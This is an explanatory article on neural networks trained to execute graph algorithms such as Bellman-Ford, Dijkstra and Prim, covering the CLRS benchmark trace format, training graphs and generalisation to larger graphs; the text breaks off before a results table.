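# Neural networks that learn graph algorithms: step-by-step training and transfer to larger graphs

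## Graphs, shortest paths and networks that pass messages

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. Road maps, computer networks and molecules can all be represented as graphs, and computer science has textbook algorithms for answering questions about them, such as which route between two nodes is shortest. Since about 2019, researchers have trained neural networks to carry out several of these algorithms step by step. Such a network is called a learned executor. The field is usually called neural algorithmic reasoning, and *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes it as the art of building networks "able to execute algorithmic computation".

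The textbook algorithm already gives the exact answer on a clean graph, so a learned copy needs some other justification. Veličković and Blundell argue that it would help with messy inputs. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm needs exactly one number for each edge, but a road with changing traffic can't be described by a single fixed number. They propose training a network on artificial graphs until it imitates the algorithm, freezing it, and then training other networks to convert raw data into its inputs and its outputs into answers. This plan only makes sense if the frozen network has learned the algorithm itself, not just how to get right answers on graphs like those in its training set.

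### What counts as learning an algorithm

An algorithm is guaranteed to produce an output with a stated property whenever its input meets a stated condition, however long the input is. For sorting, the input must be a finite list of integers, and the output is the same integers in ascending order. Training a neural network provides no such guarantee. It adjusts the network's numerical parameters until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. As Veličković and Blundell point out, even a network trained to sort may fail on lists of some lengths, or on some lists of a given length.

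A network can match only an algorithm's final output, or it can also reproduce the intermediate steps, which Veličković and Blundell treat as the strongest form of imitation. A network trained only on final answers can reach them by any computation that fits the examples, and some of those computations are easier to find than the algorithm. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* calls these easier computations "clever hacks".

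Test graphs that resemble the training graphs are bad at exposing a hack, because both contain whatever regularity it exploits. Larger graphs are better at exposing it. A human programmer works out a procedure on small examples and expects it to work on inputs of any size, and Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) held the first neural executor for graph algorithms to the same standard in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*. Correct behaviour on graphs larger than any in the training set is called size generalisation. It is evidence that a network has learned the algorithm, but not proof, since a network that passes at a hundred nodes may still fail at a thousand. Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* that existing executors cope with new inputs from the training distribution but degrade significantly on larger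 ones.

Accuracy can fall steeply on inputs larger than those used in training. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) trained a network to find the convex hull of a set of points in the plane, which is the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. The output is a sequence of pointers to input points, so one network accepts any number of points. After training on sets of 5 to 50 points, it produced exactly the right polygon in 69.6% of cases at 50 points, 50.3% at 100, 22.1% at 200 and 1.3% at 500. Yet at 500 points the polygons covered 99.2% of the true area. An approximate hull may be good enough for some purposes, but the network had not learned an exact convex-hull algorithm.

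Other work before 2019 also had mixed results. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network to read short programs character by character and predict their output. It added nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, but they scored it with teacher forcing, which inflates the result by giving the network the correct earlier digits instead of its own predictions. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) gave a network a separate memory it could read and write. They trained it on random graphs and tested it on a map of the central London Underground, where it followed seven-step directions correctly 98.8% of the time but found four-step shortest paths only 55.3% of the time.

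### A five-node graph

In a weighted graph, every edge has a number called its weight, which may stand for a distance, a time or a cost. The length of a path is the sum of its edge weights, and a shortest path between two nodes is one with the smallest possible length. A hop is a single edge of a path, whatever its weight. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. A graph's depth from a source (the chosen starting node) is the smallest number of hops within which every node can be reached from the source.

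Take five nodes, S, A, B, C and D, and six undirected edges, which paths may cross either way:

| Edge | S–A | S–B | B–A | A–C | B–C | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The source is S. Nodes A, B and C have degree 3, S has degree 2 and D has degree 1. The depth from S is 3, because the path S–A–C–D reaches D in three hops and no path does so in two. That path has length 8, but the shortest path to D, S–B–A–C–D, has four hops and length 7. Much of what follows depends on this difference between fewest hops and least weight.

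Degree and depth matter for the size test because larger graphs rarely differ only in their number of nodes. They can also have higher degrees, greater depth and longer distances, and a network may handle one of these changes but fail on another.

### Four algorithms

Breadth-first search ignores the weights and finds which nodes are reachable from the source, S. It keeps one bit per node, set to 1 once the node is reached. At the start only S has a 1, and in each round every node with a reached neighbour gets a 1 too. Round one adds A and B, round two adds C, and round three adds D, so the number of rounds equals the depth of the search.

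The Bellman-Ford algorithm keeps a number for each node, the shortest distance from the source found so far. It starts with 0 at S and infinity everywhere else. In each round every node $v$ looks at its neighbours, the set $N(v)$, and applies the rule

$$d_v \leftarrow \min\Big(d_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

where $d_u$ is the neighbour's distance after the previous round and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between them. All nodes update at once. On the example the distances develop as follows.

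| After round | S | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The column for C shows the delay caused by parallel updates. In round two, C's distance becomes 5, the smaller of 4 + 1 through A and 1 + 5 through B. In the same round, A's distance drops from 4 to 3 because the path through B is shorter than the direct edge. That improvement reaches C in round three and D in round four. According to The Gradient, after k rounds the algorithm has found every shortest path of at most k hops. A fifth round would change nothing, so the algorithm can stop.

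Bellman-Ford can also record a predecessor pointer for each node, which is the neighbour that comes before it on the best path found so far. At the end, D points to C, C to A, A to B and B to S, so following the pointers from D back to S gives the whole path. A pointer can be correct before the distance is. For example, C already points to A after round two, when its distance is still 5. A row-by-row record like the table above, with or without pointers, is called a trace, and executors are trained on traces.

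Dijkstra's algorithm finds the same distances in a different order, provided that no weight is negative. At each step it picks the unsettled node with the smallest distance, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through this node shortens the distance to any neighbour. Settling S at 0 gives A a distance of 4 and B a distance of 1. B is closer, so the algorithm settles it next, which lowers A's distance to 3 and gives C a distance of 6. Settling A at 3 lowers C's distance to 4. Settling C at 4 gives D a distance of 7, and D is settled last. A settled distance never changes, because any path found later would have to pass through a node that was still unsettled and at least as far from the source.

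Prim's algorithm finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes at the lowest total weight. It grows a tree from S, at each step adding the lightest edge that joins a node in the tree to a node outside it. In the example, it adds S–B (1), B–A (2), A–C (1) and C–D (3), for a total of 7.

Prim and Dijkstra choose the same nodes and edges in the same order here, but only because of the particular weights. Prim compares only the weight of the connecting edge, while Dijkstra compares the full distance from the source. If the edge S–A weighed 2.5 instead of 4, Dijkstra would reach A directly from S, whereas Prim would still attach it to B through the edge of weight 2. In every graph, however, both algorithms select one node at a time, so they need as many selections as there are nodes. Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford instead update all nodes in parallel and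 can finish a large, shallow graph in a few rounds.

### Message passing

A graph neural network is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. It holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every node, and most designs update these vectors by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, put the idea in general form after noticing that at least eight earlier models were variants of it. Their own interest was in molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In the notation of the example, one round computes

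$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(t)},\, h_u^{(t)},\, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after round $t$. The function $M$ computes a message from an edge's weight and the vectors of the nodes at its two ends. The aggregator $\bigoplus$ combines all the messages that arrive at a node into one vector, for instance by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The function $U$ then computes the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message. Training adjusts $M$ and $U$, which are the same at every node. Because the aggregator accepts any number of messages in any order, the same parameters can run on a graph of five nodes or five thousand, though this doesn't guarantee good answers on the larger graph.

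A Bellman-Ford round has exactly this form. The vector is a single number, the distance. The message is the neighbour's distance plus the edge weight, the aggregator is the minimum, and $U$ keeps the smaller of the old distance and the combined message. In round three, C receives 3 + 1 = 4 from A, 1 + 5 = 6 from B and infinity from D. The minimum is 4, which replaces C's old value of 5. A maximum aggregator would work equally well, since the network can store negated distances, and the larger of −4 and −6 is −4. Breadth-first search has the same form, with the maximum taken over bits.

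Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* that this resemblance, which they called algorithmic alignment, lets a network learn from fewer examples. The structure of a graph network already supplies the loops over rounds, nodes and neighbours, so training has to find only the one-line update. A plain network given the whole graph as one long list of numbers has to learn the loops as well. To measure alignment, they divide a network into modules and multiply the number of modules by the number of training examples the hardest module needs to learn its part. The lower the product, the fewer examples the whole network should need. Their proof assumes that each module trains separately on its own correct labels, a strong simplification, but an experiment without that assumption was consistent with the result. On a shortest-path game with hidden cost rules,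 only graph networks with at least four rounds of message passing generalised well, at 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23%, against 0.2% for a model that processes each object separately and then adds up the results.

The theory of Xu and colleagues counts the training examples a network needs to do well on new inputs from the same distribution, so it does not cover larger graphs, which come from a different one. A fixed number of message-passing rounds also limits how well a network can handle larger graphs. After two rounds, no information about S has reached D, which is three hops away, so a two-round network cannot compute D's distance however well it is trained. The number of rounds has to grow with the graph, so an executor applies a single message-passing unit, called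 the processor, once per algorithm step for as many steps as the input requires.

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) points out that these networks compute with continuous numbers, whose small errors can accumulate over repeated steps on larger inputs. If a trained $M$ returns 0.1 too much at every addition, D ends up at 7.4 instead of 7. The excess grows with each hop, and on a long enough path it makes the network choose a rival path with fewer hops, so the predecessor pointer is wrong too. Bellman-Ford has no such drift because its additions are exact. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) attribute the mismatch to arithmetic, since neural networks multiply and add real numbers while algorithms of this family add and take minima. Data flows the same way in both, but the network has to learn to approximate the algorithm's arithmetic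 through training.

Prim's and Dijkstra's algorithms fit message passing less well than Bellman-Ford does. They update values along edges, but to choose the next node they compare candidates from across the graph, many of which are not connected by an edge. A single round of messages between neighbours is not enough to make that choice, so an executor for either algorithm also needs a way to compare all the nodes at once.

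## Turning an algorithm into training examples

To make training data for an executor, a program runs the algorithm on thousands of random graphs and saves its state after every step. Early research groups made different choices about what to save and which graphs to use, which made their results hard to compare. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) proposed a common format, which much of the later work adopted. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*.

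Veličković and colleagues kept 30 of the textbook's 94 candidate algorithms and data structures. They left out NP-hard problems, because nobody knows how to compute the correct answers reliably on large inputs. They also left out tasks whose answer is a number, data structures that don't solve a task of their own, and algorithms such as merge sort that need extra memory not attached to any input object. Twelve of the 30 are graph algorithms, including breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra and Prim. The other 18 deal with lists, strings, points in the plane and similar inputs, which the format also turns into graphs. In sorting, for instance, every list item becomes a node, and a pointer from each item to the one before it records the order.

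### Stages, locations and types

In the CLRS format, every recorded quantity is a feature with a stage, a location and a type. The stage is input, output or hint. Inputs and outputs occur once per trace, while hints are the successive intermediate states. The location is the nodes, the edges or the whole graph, and it determines how many values the feature has. On the five-node graph, a node feature has 5 values, an edge feature has 25 (one for each ordered pair of nodes) and a graph feature has one.

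A feature's type determines how the network encodes and predicts it, and which loss, or measure of error, training tries to reduce.

| Type | Content | Usual loss | Example in Dijkstra's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | A real number | Mean squared error | Distance from the source |
| Categorical | One of K classes | Cross-entropy | None |
| Mask | Yes or no | Binary cross-entropy | Whether a node is settled |
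| Mask-one | Yes for exactly one node | Cross-entropy over the nodes | The current node |
| Pointer | A reference to one node | Cross-entropy over the nodes | The predecessor |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct choice. For a pointer, the network computes a score $s_{vu}$ for every node $u$ that $v$ might point to. If the correct target is $p(v)$, the loss at node $v$ is

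$$L_v = -\log \frac{e^{s_{v,p(v)}}}{\sum_{u} e^{s_{vu}}}$$

The loss at a node is 0.36 if the network gives the correct predecessor a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if the probability is only 0.1. For a distance, the loss is the square of the error, so predicting 5.8 instead of 6 gives a loss of 0.04. In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (2022), Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues trained one network on all 30 algorithms. They averaged the hint losses over features and steps, then added the output loss.

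### Dijkstra's algorithm as a trace

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a queue of nodes waiting to be settled, and textbooks differ on when a node joins it. *Dijkstra's Algorithms* (Jamshidpey and Roberts, 2025) puts every node in the queue at the start, most of them at distance infinity. Lecture notes from TU Ilmenau add a node only when the algorithm first finds a path to it. The trace below follows the Ilmenau version because its queue also shows which unsettled nodes already have a distance. A network needs some marker of this kind because it can't use infinity as a number. For Bellman-Ford, Veličković and colleagues mark unreached nodes with a separate yes-or-no hint.

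The trace has four inputs. Each node has a position, a number between 0 and 1 that identifies it. A mask-one feature marks the source S, an edge scalar gives each edge's weight, and an edge mask records which edges exist. The standard CLRS networks need the edge mask to preserve the original graph because they connect every pair of nodes, as *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) explains.

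The hints then change as follows. An entry such as "3, B" means that the node's distance is 3 and it points to B. S always has distance 0 and points to itself.

| After step | Current node | Settled | In the queue | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | none | S | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | S | S | A, B | 4, S | 1, S | – | – |
| 2 | B | S, B | A, C | 3, B | 1, S | 6, B | – |
| 3 | A | S, B, A | C | 3, B | 1, S | 4, A | – |
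| 4 | C | S, B, A, C | D | 3, B | 1, S | 4, A | 7, C |
| 5 | D | all | none | 3, B | 1, S | 4, A | 7, C |

Each row is one hint, and a network receives it as five lists. In the order S, A, B, C, D, the hint after step 2 is:

- distances (scalar): 0, 3, 1, 6, 0
- predecessor pointers (pointer): S, B, S, B, D
- settled nodes (mask): 1, 0, 1, 0, 0
- queue membership (mask): 0, 1, 0, 1, 0
- current node (mask-one): 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

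D's distance of 0 and its pointer to itself are placeholders. The two masks together show that D is unreached, because it is neither settled nor in the queue. The output is the last list of pointers: S, B, S, A, C. It has five values, while the six hints have 150 in total, so a trace gives the network far more to imitate than the answer alone.

Traces of different graphs can have different lengths. The CLRS software library, described in Google DeepMind's *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2021), pads every trace to the length of the longest one in the dataset and stores the true length so that training can ignore the padding. Veličković and colleagues also used the true length in testing, running the network for exactly as many steps as the algorithm had taken, so the network didn't have to determine when to stop.

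### Pointers, ties and skipped loops

Path lengths appear in the trace only as hints and don't count toward the benchmark score. Veličković and colleagues excluded numerical outputs because the fair way to score a number depends on how the network represents it. One earlier paper on shortest paths had used binary digits and another had used floating-point numbers, and they measured accuracy differently. A predecessor pointer is either right or wrong. It also always refers to a node in the graph, whatever the graph's size, whereas distances in a large graph can be greater than any in the training set.

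A pointer score can still be misleading because it doesn't measure how much a wrong pointer lengthens the paths. Suppose a network gets every pointer in the example right except A's, which it sends to S instead of B. Four of five pointers are correct, so node accuracy is 80%. But the paths to C and D also run through A, so three of the five nodes now have a path that is one unit too long. In a different graph, the wrong pointer might add almost no length, and the score would be the same.

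Sometimes two pointers are equally good. In the CLRS version of breadth-first search, the network predicts a parent for each node as well as a reached bit. In the example, the search reaches C from A and B in the same round, so either is a valid parent, but the training target can include only one. Veličković and colleagues break such ties by choosing the node with the smaller position, which is A if the positions follow the alphabet. A network that chose B would be marked wrong, so it has to learn the tie-breaking rule along with the search. In Dijkstra's algorithm, random real-valued weights make exact ties very unlikely, so the rule rarely matters.

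Veličković and colleagues spaced the values of the position feature evenly, so the gaps between them shrink as the graph grows, and a network can learn to depend on the gaps in its training data. Ibarz and colleagues replaced these values with random numbers, sorted to keep the original order. They also found that 11 of the 30 algorithms had a hint that never changed during a run. These hints were trivial to predict, but the network could overfit to their values at the training size, so Ibarz and colleagues made them inputs instead.

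The trace above leaves out the two inner loops of Dijkstra's algorithm, the search for the smallest distance and the pass over the chosen node's neighbours, because a graph network can process all the nodes at once. Veličković and colleagues skipped such loops wherever the order of the operations made no difference. On a graph with 64 nodes and 504 edges, Dijkstra's algorithm makes 1,008 edge checks, because it checks each edge from both ends, but a trace without the inner loops has only 64 steps.

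They also tried to make every hint predictable from the one before it with a single round of messages. The processor gets only one round per recorded step, so it cannot produce a state that depends on information two rounds away. In step 2 of the example, A needs three pieces of information in one round to lower its distance from 4 to 3. These are B's distance, the weight of the edge between them, and the fact that no other node in the queue is closer to the source than B. The need to compare B with the rest of the queue is one reason for letting every node send messages to every other.

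Predictability also requires each hint to contain everything the algorithm remembers. Without the two masks, a model couldn't tell from the distances after step 2 that A comes next, because S and B have smaller distances and only the masks show that they are settled. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues, 2024), which converts the traces to text for language models, gives up this property. It prints only the variable that eventually becomes the output, so that a trace fits into a model's limited context. For Dijkstra's algorithm, that would leave only the pointers, and a model would have to recompute the distances at every step.

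### Parallel and sequential algorithms

Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford produce the same pointers whenever the shortest paths are unique, so as training tasks they differ only in their hints. Bellman-Ford has no queue, settled nodes or current node, and the length of its trace depends on the number of hops in the shortest path with the most hops, not on the number of nodes. On a square grid of 1,600 nodes with the source in a corner, Dijkstra's algorithm takes 1,600 steps, while Bellman-Ford needs at least 78 rounds but may need fewer than 100. On a single long chain of nodes, the two take almost the same number of steps.

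An executor works from its own earlier predictions, so a longer trace gives it more chances to go wrong. If each step were 99.9% likely to be right and no later step repaired a mistake, a 78-step run would succeed 92% of the time and a 1,600-step run only 20%. This comparison is crude because a Bellman-Ford round updates every node and may be harder to get right than a single step of Dijkstra's algorithm.

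Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, argued that sequential algorithms also waste most of a graph network's work. They define node efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{C(n)}{n \cdot t(n)}$$

where $C(n)$ is the number of operations the algorithm needs on a single processor, $n$ is the number of nodes and $t(n)$ is the number of rounds the network runs. A strictly sequential algorithm needs a round for each operation, so $t(n) = C(n)$ and the efficiency is $1/n$, which is below 2% at 64 nodes. The idle nodes still receive messages in every round, and the network has to learn to ignore them and keep each idle node's state unchanged. An efficient parallel algorithm keeps a constant share of the nodes busy at any size.

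They tried the idea on three tasks, training networks on inputs of 4 to 16 items and testing them on inputs of 64. The scores below are averages over three training runs of an ordinary message-passing network. A strongly connected component is a set of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another.

| Task | Sequential algorithm | Score | Parallel algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
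| Searching a sorted list | Binary search | 79.8% | Comparing all items at once | 100% |
| Sorting | Bubble sort | 34.5% | Odd-even transposition sort | 52.4% |
| Strongly connected components | Kosaraju's algorithm | 34.0% | Divide and conquer | 75.0% |

The parallel version also scored higher with each of the three other networks Engelmayer and colleagues tried at this size. Its training took less than half as long for searching and for components, and less than a quarter as long for sorting. The sorting scores are the weakest evidence because the parallel result had a standard deviation of 23 points across runs. When they shrank the network's hidden state from 128 numbers per node to 8, bubble sort scored higher than the parallel sort, at 40.8% against 30.6%.

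The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of parallelism. Kosaraju's algorithm relies on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up. Graph networks learn this kind of search badly. The divide-and-conquer method relies on breadth-first search, which they learn well. The two methods are equally inefficient by the worst-case measure, and Engelmayer and colleagues concluded that efficiency is only loosely related to accuracy. They also stopped training after 2,000 iterations, a fifth of the 10,000 in the original CLRS experiments, which favours whichever algorithm is quicker to learn.

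Shortest paths were not among the tasks tested, and the advantage may be smaller there. The CLRS version of Dijkstra's algorithm is already partly parallel because its inner loops are removed. At 64 nodes, the original message-passing baseline scored 91.5% on it and 92.0% on Bellman-Ford, so the choice between them made little difference to accuracy at that size. The case for Bellman-Ford is stronger on graphs with thousands of nodes, where its trace can be many times shorter than Dijkstra's.

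### Choosing the training graphs

The original CLRS dataset has 1,000 training traces per algorithm, all on inputs of 16 nodes. For most algorithms it also has 32 validation traces at the same size and 32 test traces at 64 nodes. Most of the graphs are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair of nodes is linked at random with a fixed probability $p$. The edge weights are random numbers between 0 and 1.

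A network can overfit to a fixed set of graphs of one size. Ibarz and colleagues therefore generated new examples throughout training, mixed graph sizes up to 16 nodes and varied $p$. Changing $p$ changes the number of hops between nodes, and therefore the length of many algorithms' traces. According to Minder and colleagues, the CLRS generator picks a number from 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and squares it to get $p$. At $p = 0.81$, a 16-node graph has about 97 of the 120 possible edges, and most nodes are direct neighbours of the source. At $p = 0.01$, it has about one edge, and in 86% of cases the source has no neighbours, so the search reaches no other node.

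Adding nodes to an Erdős–Rényi graph without changing $p$ raises the degrees and shortens the paths between nodes. With $p = 0.25$, the average degree is just under 4 at 16 nodes and just under 16 at 64, while the share of node pairs more than two hops apart falls from about 30% to 1.4%. A test on the 64-node graphs therefore measures how well a neural network handles more neighbours and more candidates, but hardly measures whether it can carry information over long distances. In a road network, by contrast, a bigger map has more junctions, but each junction still joins only a few roads, and the longest routes have many more hops.

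Minder and colleagues lowered the edge probability as graphs grow, setting

$$p = c\,\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

with $c$ drawn at random between 1 and 2. That is just enough to keep most graphs connected, and they made sure that all of them were. The average degree then rises only slowly, from between 2.6 and 5.2 at 16 nodes to between 7.4 and 14.7 at 1,600. They trained on these sparse graphs and added two other families for testing. Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which each node has links to its 4, 6 or 8 nearest neighbours, and the generator then redirects between 5% and 20% of the edges to random nodes. Delaunay graphs connect random points in the plane into triangles without any edges crossing, so their average degree stays below 6 at every size, much as in a road map.

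The range of weights also limits the distances a network encounters in training. Dividing every weight in the five-node example by ten would bring the weights into the CLRS range without changing any pointer. Long paths are harder to rescale. In a 16-node training graph with weights below 1, a shortest path has at most 15 edges, so its length is below 15. A route of 100 edges with an average weight of 0.5 has a length of 50, so a network has to add and compare distances more than three times as large as any in its training graphs could be. Scaling the route down to the training range would also shrink its individual weights.

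## The first neural executor of 2019

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković and colleagues trained graph networks to imitate breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm. Dijkstra's algorithm was not among them. It followed two years later, when Xhonneux, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a slightly altered version of the network on it for *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*

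Almost all earlier networks for such tasks had learned only from the correct final answers. In a retrospective in The Gradient, Veličković identified three design choices behind the 2019 executor. The executor repeats one processor for as many steps as the input needs, combines messages by taking their maximum, and learns from the algorithm's state after every step.

### One processor, many steps

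The design is called encode-process-decode. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) defines it as an encoder that turns the input graph into vectors, a core network that updates them several times with the same parameters, and a decoder that turns the result into an output. Hamrick, Allen and colleagues had used it in *Relational inductive bias for physical construction in humans and machines* (2018) to decide which blocks of an unstable tower to glue together. Repeating the round of messages once greatly improved their network's predictions, because whether two blocks need glue can depend on blocks further away.

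The executor goes through the whole cycle once per algorithm step. For an algorithm $A$, a node $v$ and a step $t$, it computes

$$z_v^{(t)} = f_A\big(x_v^{(t)},\, h_v^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad H^{(t)} = P\big(Z^{(t)}, E\big), \qquad y_v^{(t)} = g_A\big(z_v^{(t)},\, h_v^{(t)}\big)$$

The encoder $f_A$ combines the node's current input $x_v$ with its previous hidden state $h_v$, a list of 32 numbers that are all initially zero. The processor $P$ takes all the nodes' encoded vectors, $Z$, and the edge weights, $E$. It runs one round of message passing and returns the new hidden states, $H$. The decoder $g_A$ computes the output $y_v$ from the node's encoded vector and new hidden state. In Bellman-Ford, the input is the node's distance, and the output is its new distance and its predecessor. The new distance becomes the next step's input.

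Each algorithm has its own encoder and decoder, but all algorithms share the processor. The encoders and decoders are linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so most of the computation happens in the processor.

A fourth part, the termination network $T_A$, decides when to stop:

$$\tau^{(t)} = \sigma\big(T_A(H^{(t)},\, \bar h^{(t)})\big)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the hidden states, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of stopping. The run ends once this probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or, if it never does, after as many steps as there are nodes. (The published text gives $\tau > 0.5$ as the condition for continuing, which contradicts its own definition of $\tau$.) Xhonneux and colleagues later replaced the linear termination layer with a message-passing one, because the right moment to stop depends on whether any remaining node can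 still be reached.

A small scoring network predicts predecessors by processing one edge at a time. It takes the hidden states of the two end nodes and the weight of the edge, and returns a score $s_{vu}$. A softmax, the fraction inside the pointer loss given earlier, turns the scores into probabilities over only the neighbours of $v$, which include $v$ itself because every node has an extra edge to itself. Restricting the choice to neighbours makes guessing easier than the size of the graph suggests. A node at the tip of a tree has two candidates, and a node in a ladder-shaped graph has at most four, so a network that picked at random would get a quarter or more of these pointers right.

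Training reduces four losses at once: binary cross-entropy for whether breadth-first search has reached each node, mean squared error for the distances, cross-entropy for the predecessors, and binary cross-entropy for the decision to stop. For Prim's algorithm, a cross-entropy over the nodes not yet in the tree replaces the first two losses and trains the network to choose which node to add next.

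### Seven hundred small graphs

The training set held 100 graphs from each of seven families, all with 20 nodes:

- ladders, which are two parallel paths joined by rungs
- two-dimensional grids
- random trees
- Erdős–Rényi graphs, with an edge probability of $\log_2 n / n$ but never more than 0.5
- Barabási–Albert graphs, in which every new node attaches to existing ones by four or five edges, so that a few nodes become hubs
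- "4-Community" graphs, made of four groups with an edge probability of 0.7 inside a group and 0.01 between groups
- "4-Caveman" graphs, made of four fully connected groups that then lose about 70% of their internal edges and gain a few shortcuts

As a ladder graph grows, its paths get longer, but each node still has at most three neighbours. No node is more than 10 hops from the source in a ladder of 20 nodes, while the distance can reach 750 hops in a ladder of 1,500. In a 4-Community graph, the paths stay short but the nodes gain neighbours. The average node has 2.8 neighbours inside its group at 20 nodes, 16.8 at 100 and about 262 at 1,500. At 20 nodes, a 4-Community graph should also have only 1.5 edges between groups on average, and connecting all four groups takes at least three. Unless the generator repaired disconnected graphs, the executor was seldom trained on paths that crossed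 between groups.

Edge weights were random numbers between 0.2 and 1. Dividing the weights of the five-node example by five puts them in this range. Since a network can't use infinity, Veličković and colleagues gave every unreached node a starting distance equal to the length of the longest shortest path in the graph plus 1. In the rescaled example, that path leads to D and has length 1.4, so A, B, C and D all start at 2.4. This placeholder depends on the finished solution, so anyone running the executor on a new graph would have to estimate it.

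The test set had five graphs per family at each size, or 35 graphs per size. At 20 nodes, those graphs have 700 pointers in total, so a gap of one percentage point is seven pointers. The tables also don't show the spread across training runs, so small differences mean little.

### Why a maximum suits these algorithms

Xu and colleagues released their theory of algorithmic alignment at about the same time. In symbols, their measure of alignment, the number of modules times the examples that the hardest module needs, is

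$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$$

Here $f_i$ is the function that module $i$ must learn, and $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ is the number of examples the module needs to come within $\epsilon$ of $f_i$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs.

One of their experiments shows how much accuracy a plain network can lose when it has to learn a loop. The task was to find the difference between the largest and the smallest value in a set of treasures. A plain network given the treasures as one long list reached 9% accuracy. When the treasures came sorted by value, the same kind of network was always right, because it only had to learn subtraction.

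Alignment with Bellman-Ford is a good reason to use message passing, but it doesn't determine the aggregator. Xu and colleagues summed the messages in their experiments. They also argued that graph networks should suit dynamic programming in general, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems. Dudzik and Veličković later observed that this link was mentioned only in passing and demonstrated on a single algorithm, Bellman-Ford.

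The choice of aggregator matters because a node can have many neighbours. In round three of the five-node example, with the original weights, C receives offers of 4 from A and 6 from B. D has no distance yet, so it can be left out. Suppose C had ten more neighbours, each with an offer of 6, and A's offer then fell to 3.

| Offers at C | Minimum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
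| 4, and eleven times 6 | 4 | 5.83 | 70 |
| 3, and eleven times 6 | 3 | 5.75 | 69 |

The ten useless offers do not change the minimum. They multiply the sum by seven, so in the next round C would pass on a number much larger than any in training. The mean stays in range, but the one offer that matters has a weight of only one twelfth, so improving it by 1 moves the mean by only 0.08. A maximum over negated distances behaves like the minimum.

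Choosing the maximum as the aggregator went against received opinion in 2019, as Veličković recalls in The Gradient. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) had ranked aggregators by how much they preserve of a node's neighbourhood. A sum can preserve every message and how often it occurs, a mean only the proportions, and a maximum only which distinct messages are present. A maximum therefore gives the same result for a node with two identical neighbours as for a node with three, whereas a sum can tell them apart. This is a serious weakness when the task is to distinguish molecules, but it does no harm when finding shortest paths, because another path of the same length doesn't change the shortest distance.

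A sum can still imitate a minimum if the message function transforms its inputs suitably, for instance through exponentials. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explained why this fails on larger graphs. Standard multi-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, soon behave like linear functions outside the range of their training data. With a minimum built in, the message function only has to learn $d_u + w_{uv}$, which is linear and can therefore carry over to larger distances, whereas with a sum it has to learn a nonlinear function, and its approximation becomes linear beyond the training data. They proved a version of this claim for a simpler task, finding the highest degree in a graph. For shortest paths, they showed experimentally that networks that took minimums did better than networks with sums on new graph sizes,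 structures and weights. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) later gave a proof for shortest paths under a special training loss.

The ReLUs in the 2019 executor interfered with finding minimum distances. A network with a maximum aggregator can find a minimum by storing distances as negative numbers, but a ReLU sets these to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues removed the ReLUs from the processor for this reason. A network with ReLUs can instead store a constant minus the distance, but this works only for distances up to that constant.

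### Results for shortest paths

Veličković and colleagues trained each network on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford together. Besides message passing with three aggregators, they tested graph attention networks, which compute a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors, and an LSTM, a sequence model that received the graph as a list of edges. The table gives the share of predecessors predicted correctly at the last step and the mean squared error of the distances, averaged over all steps.

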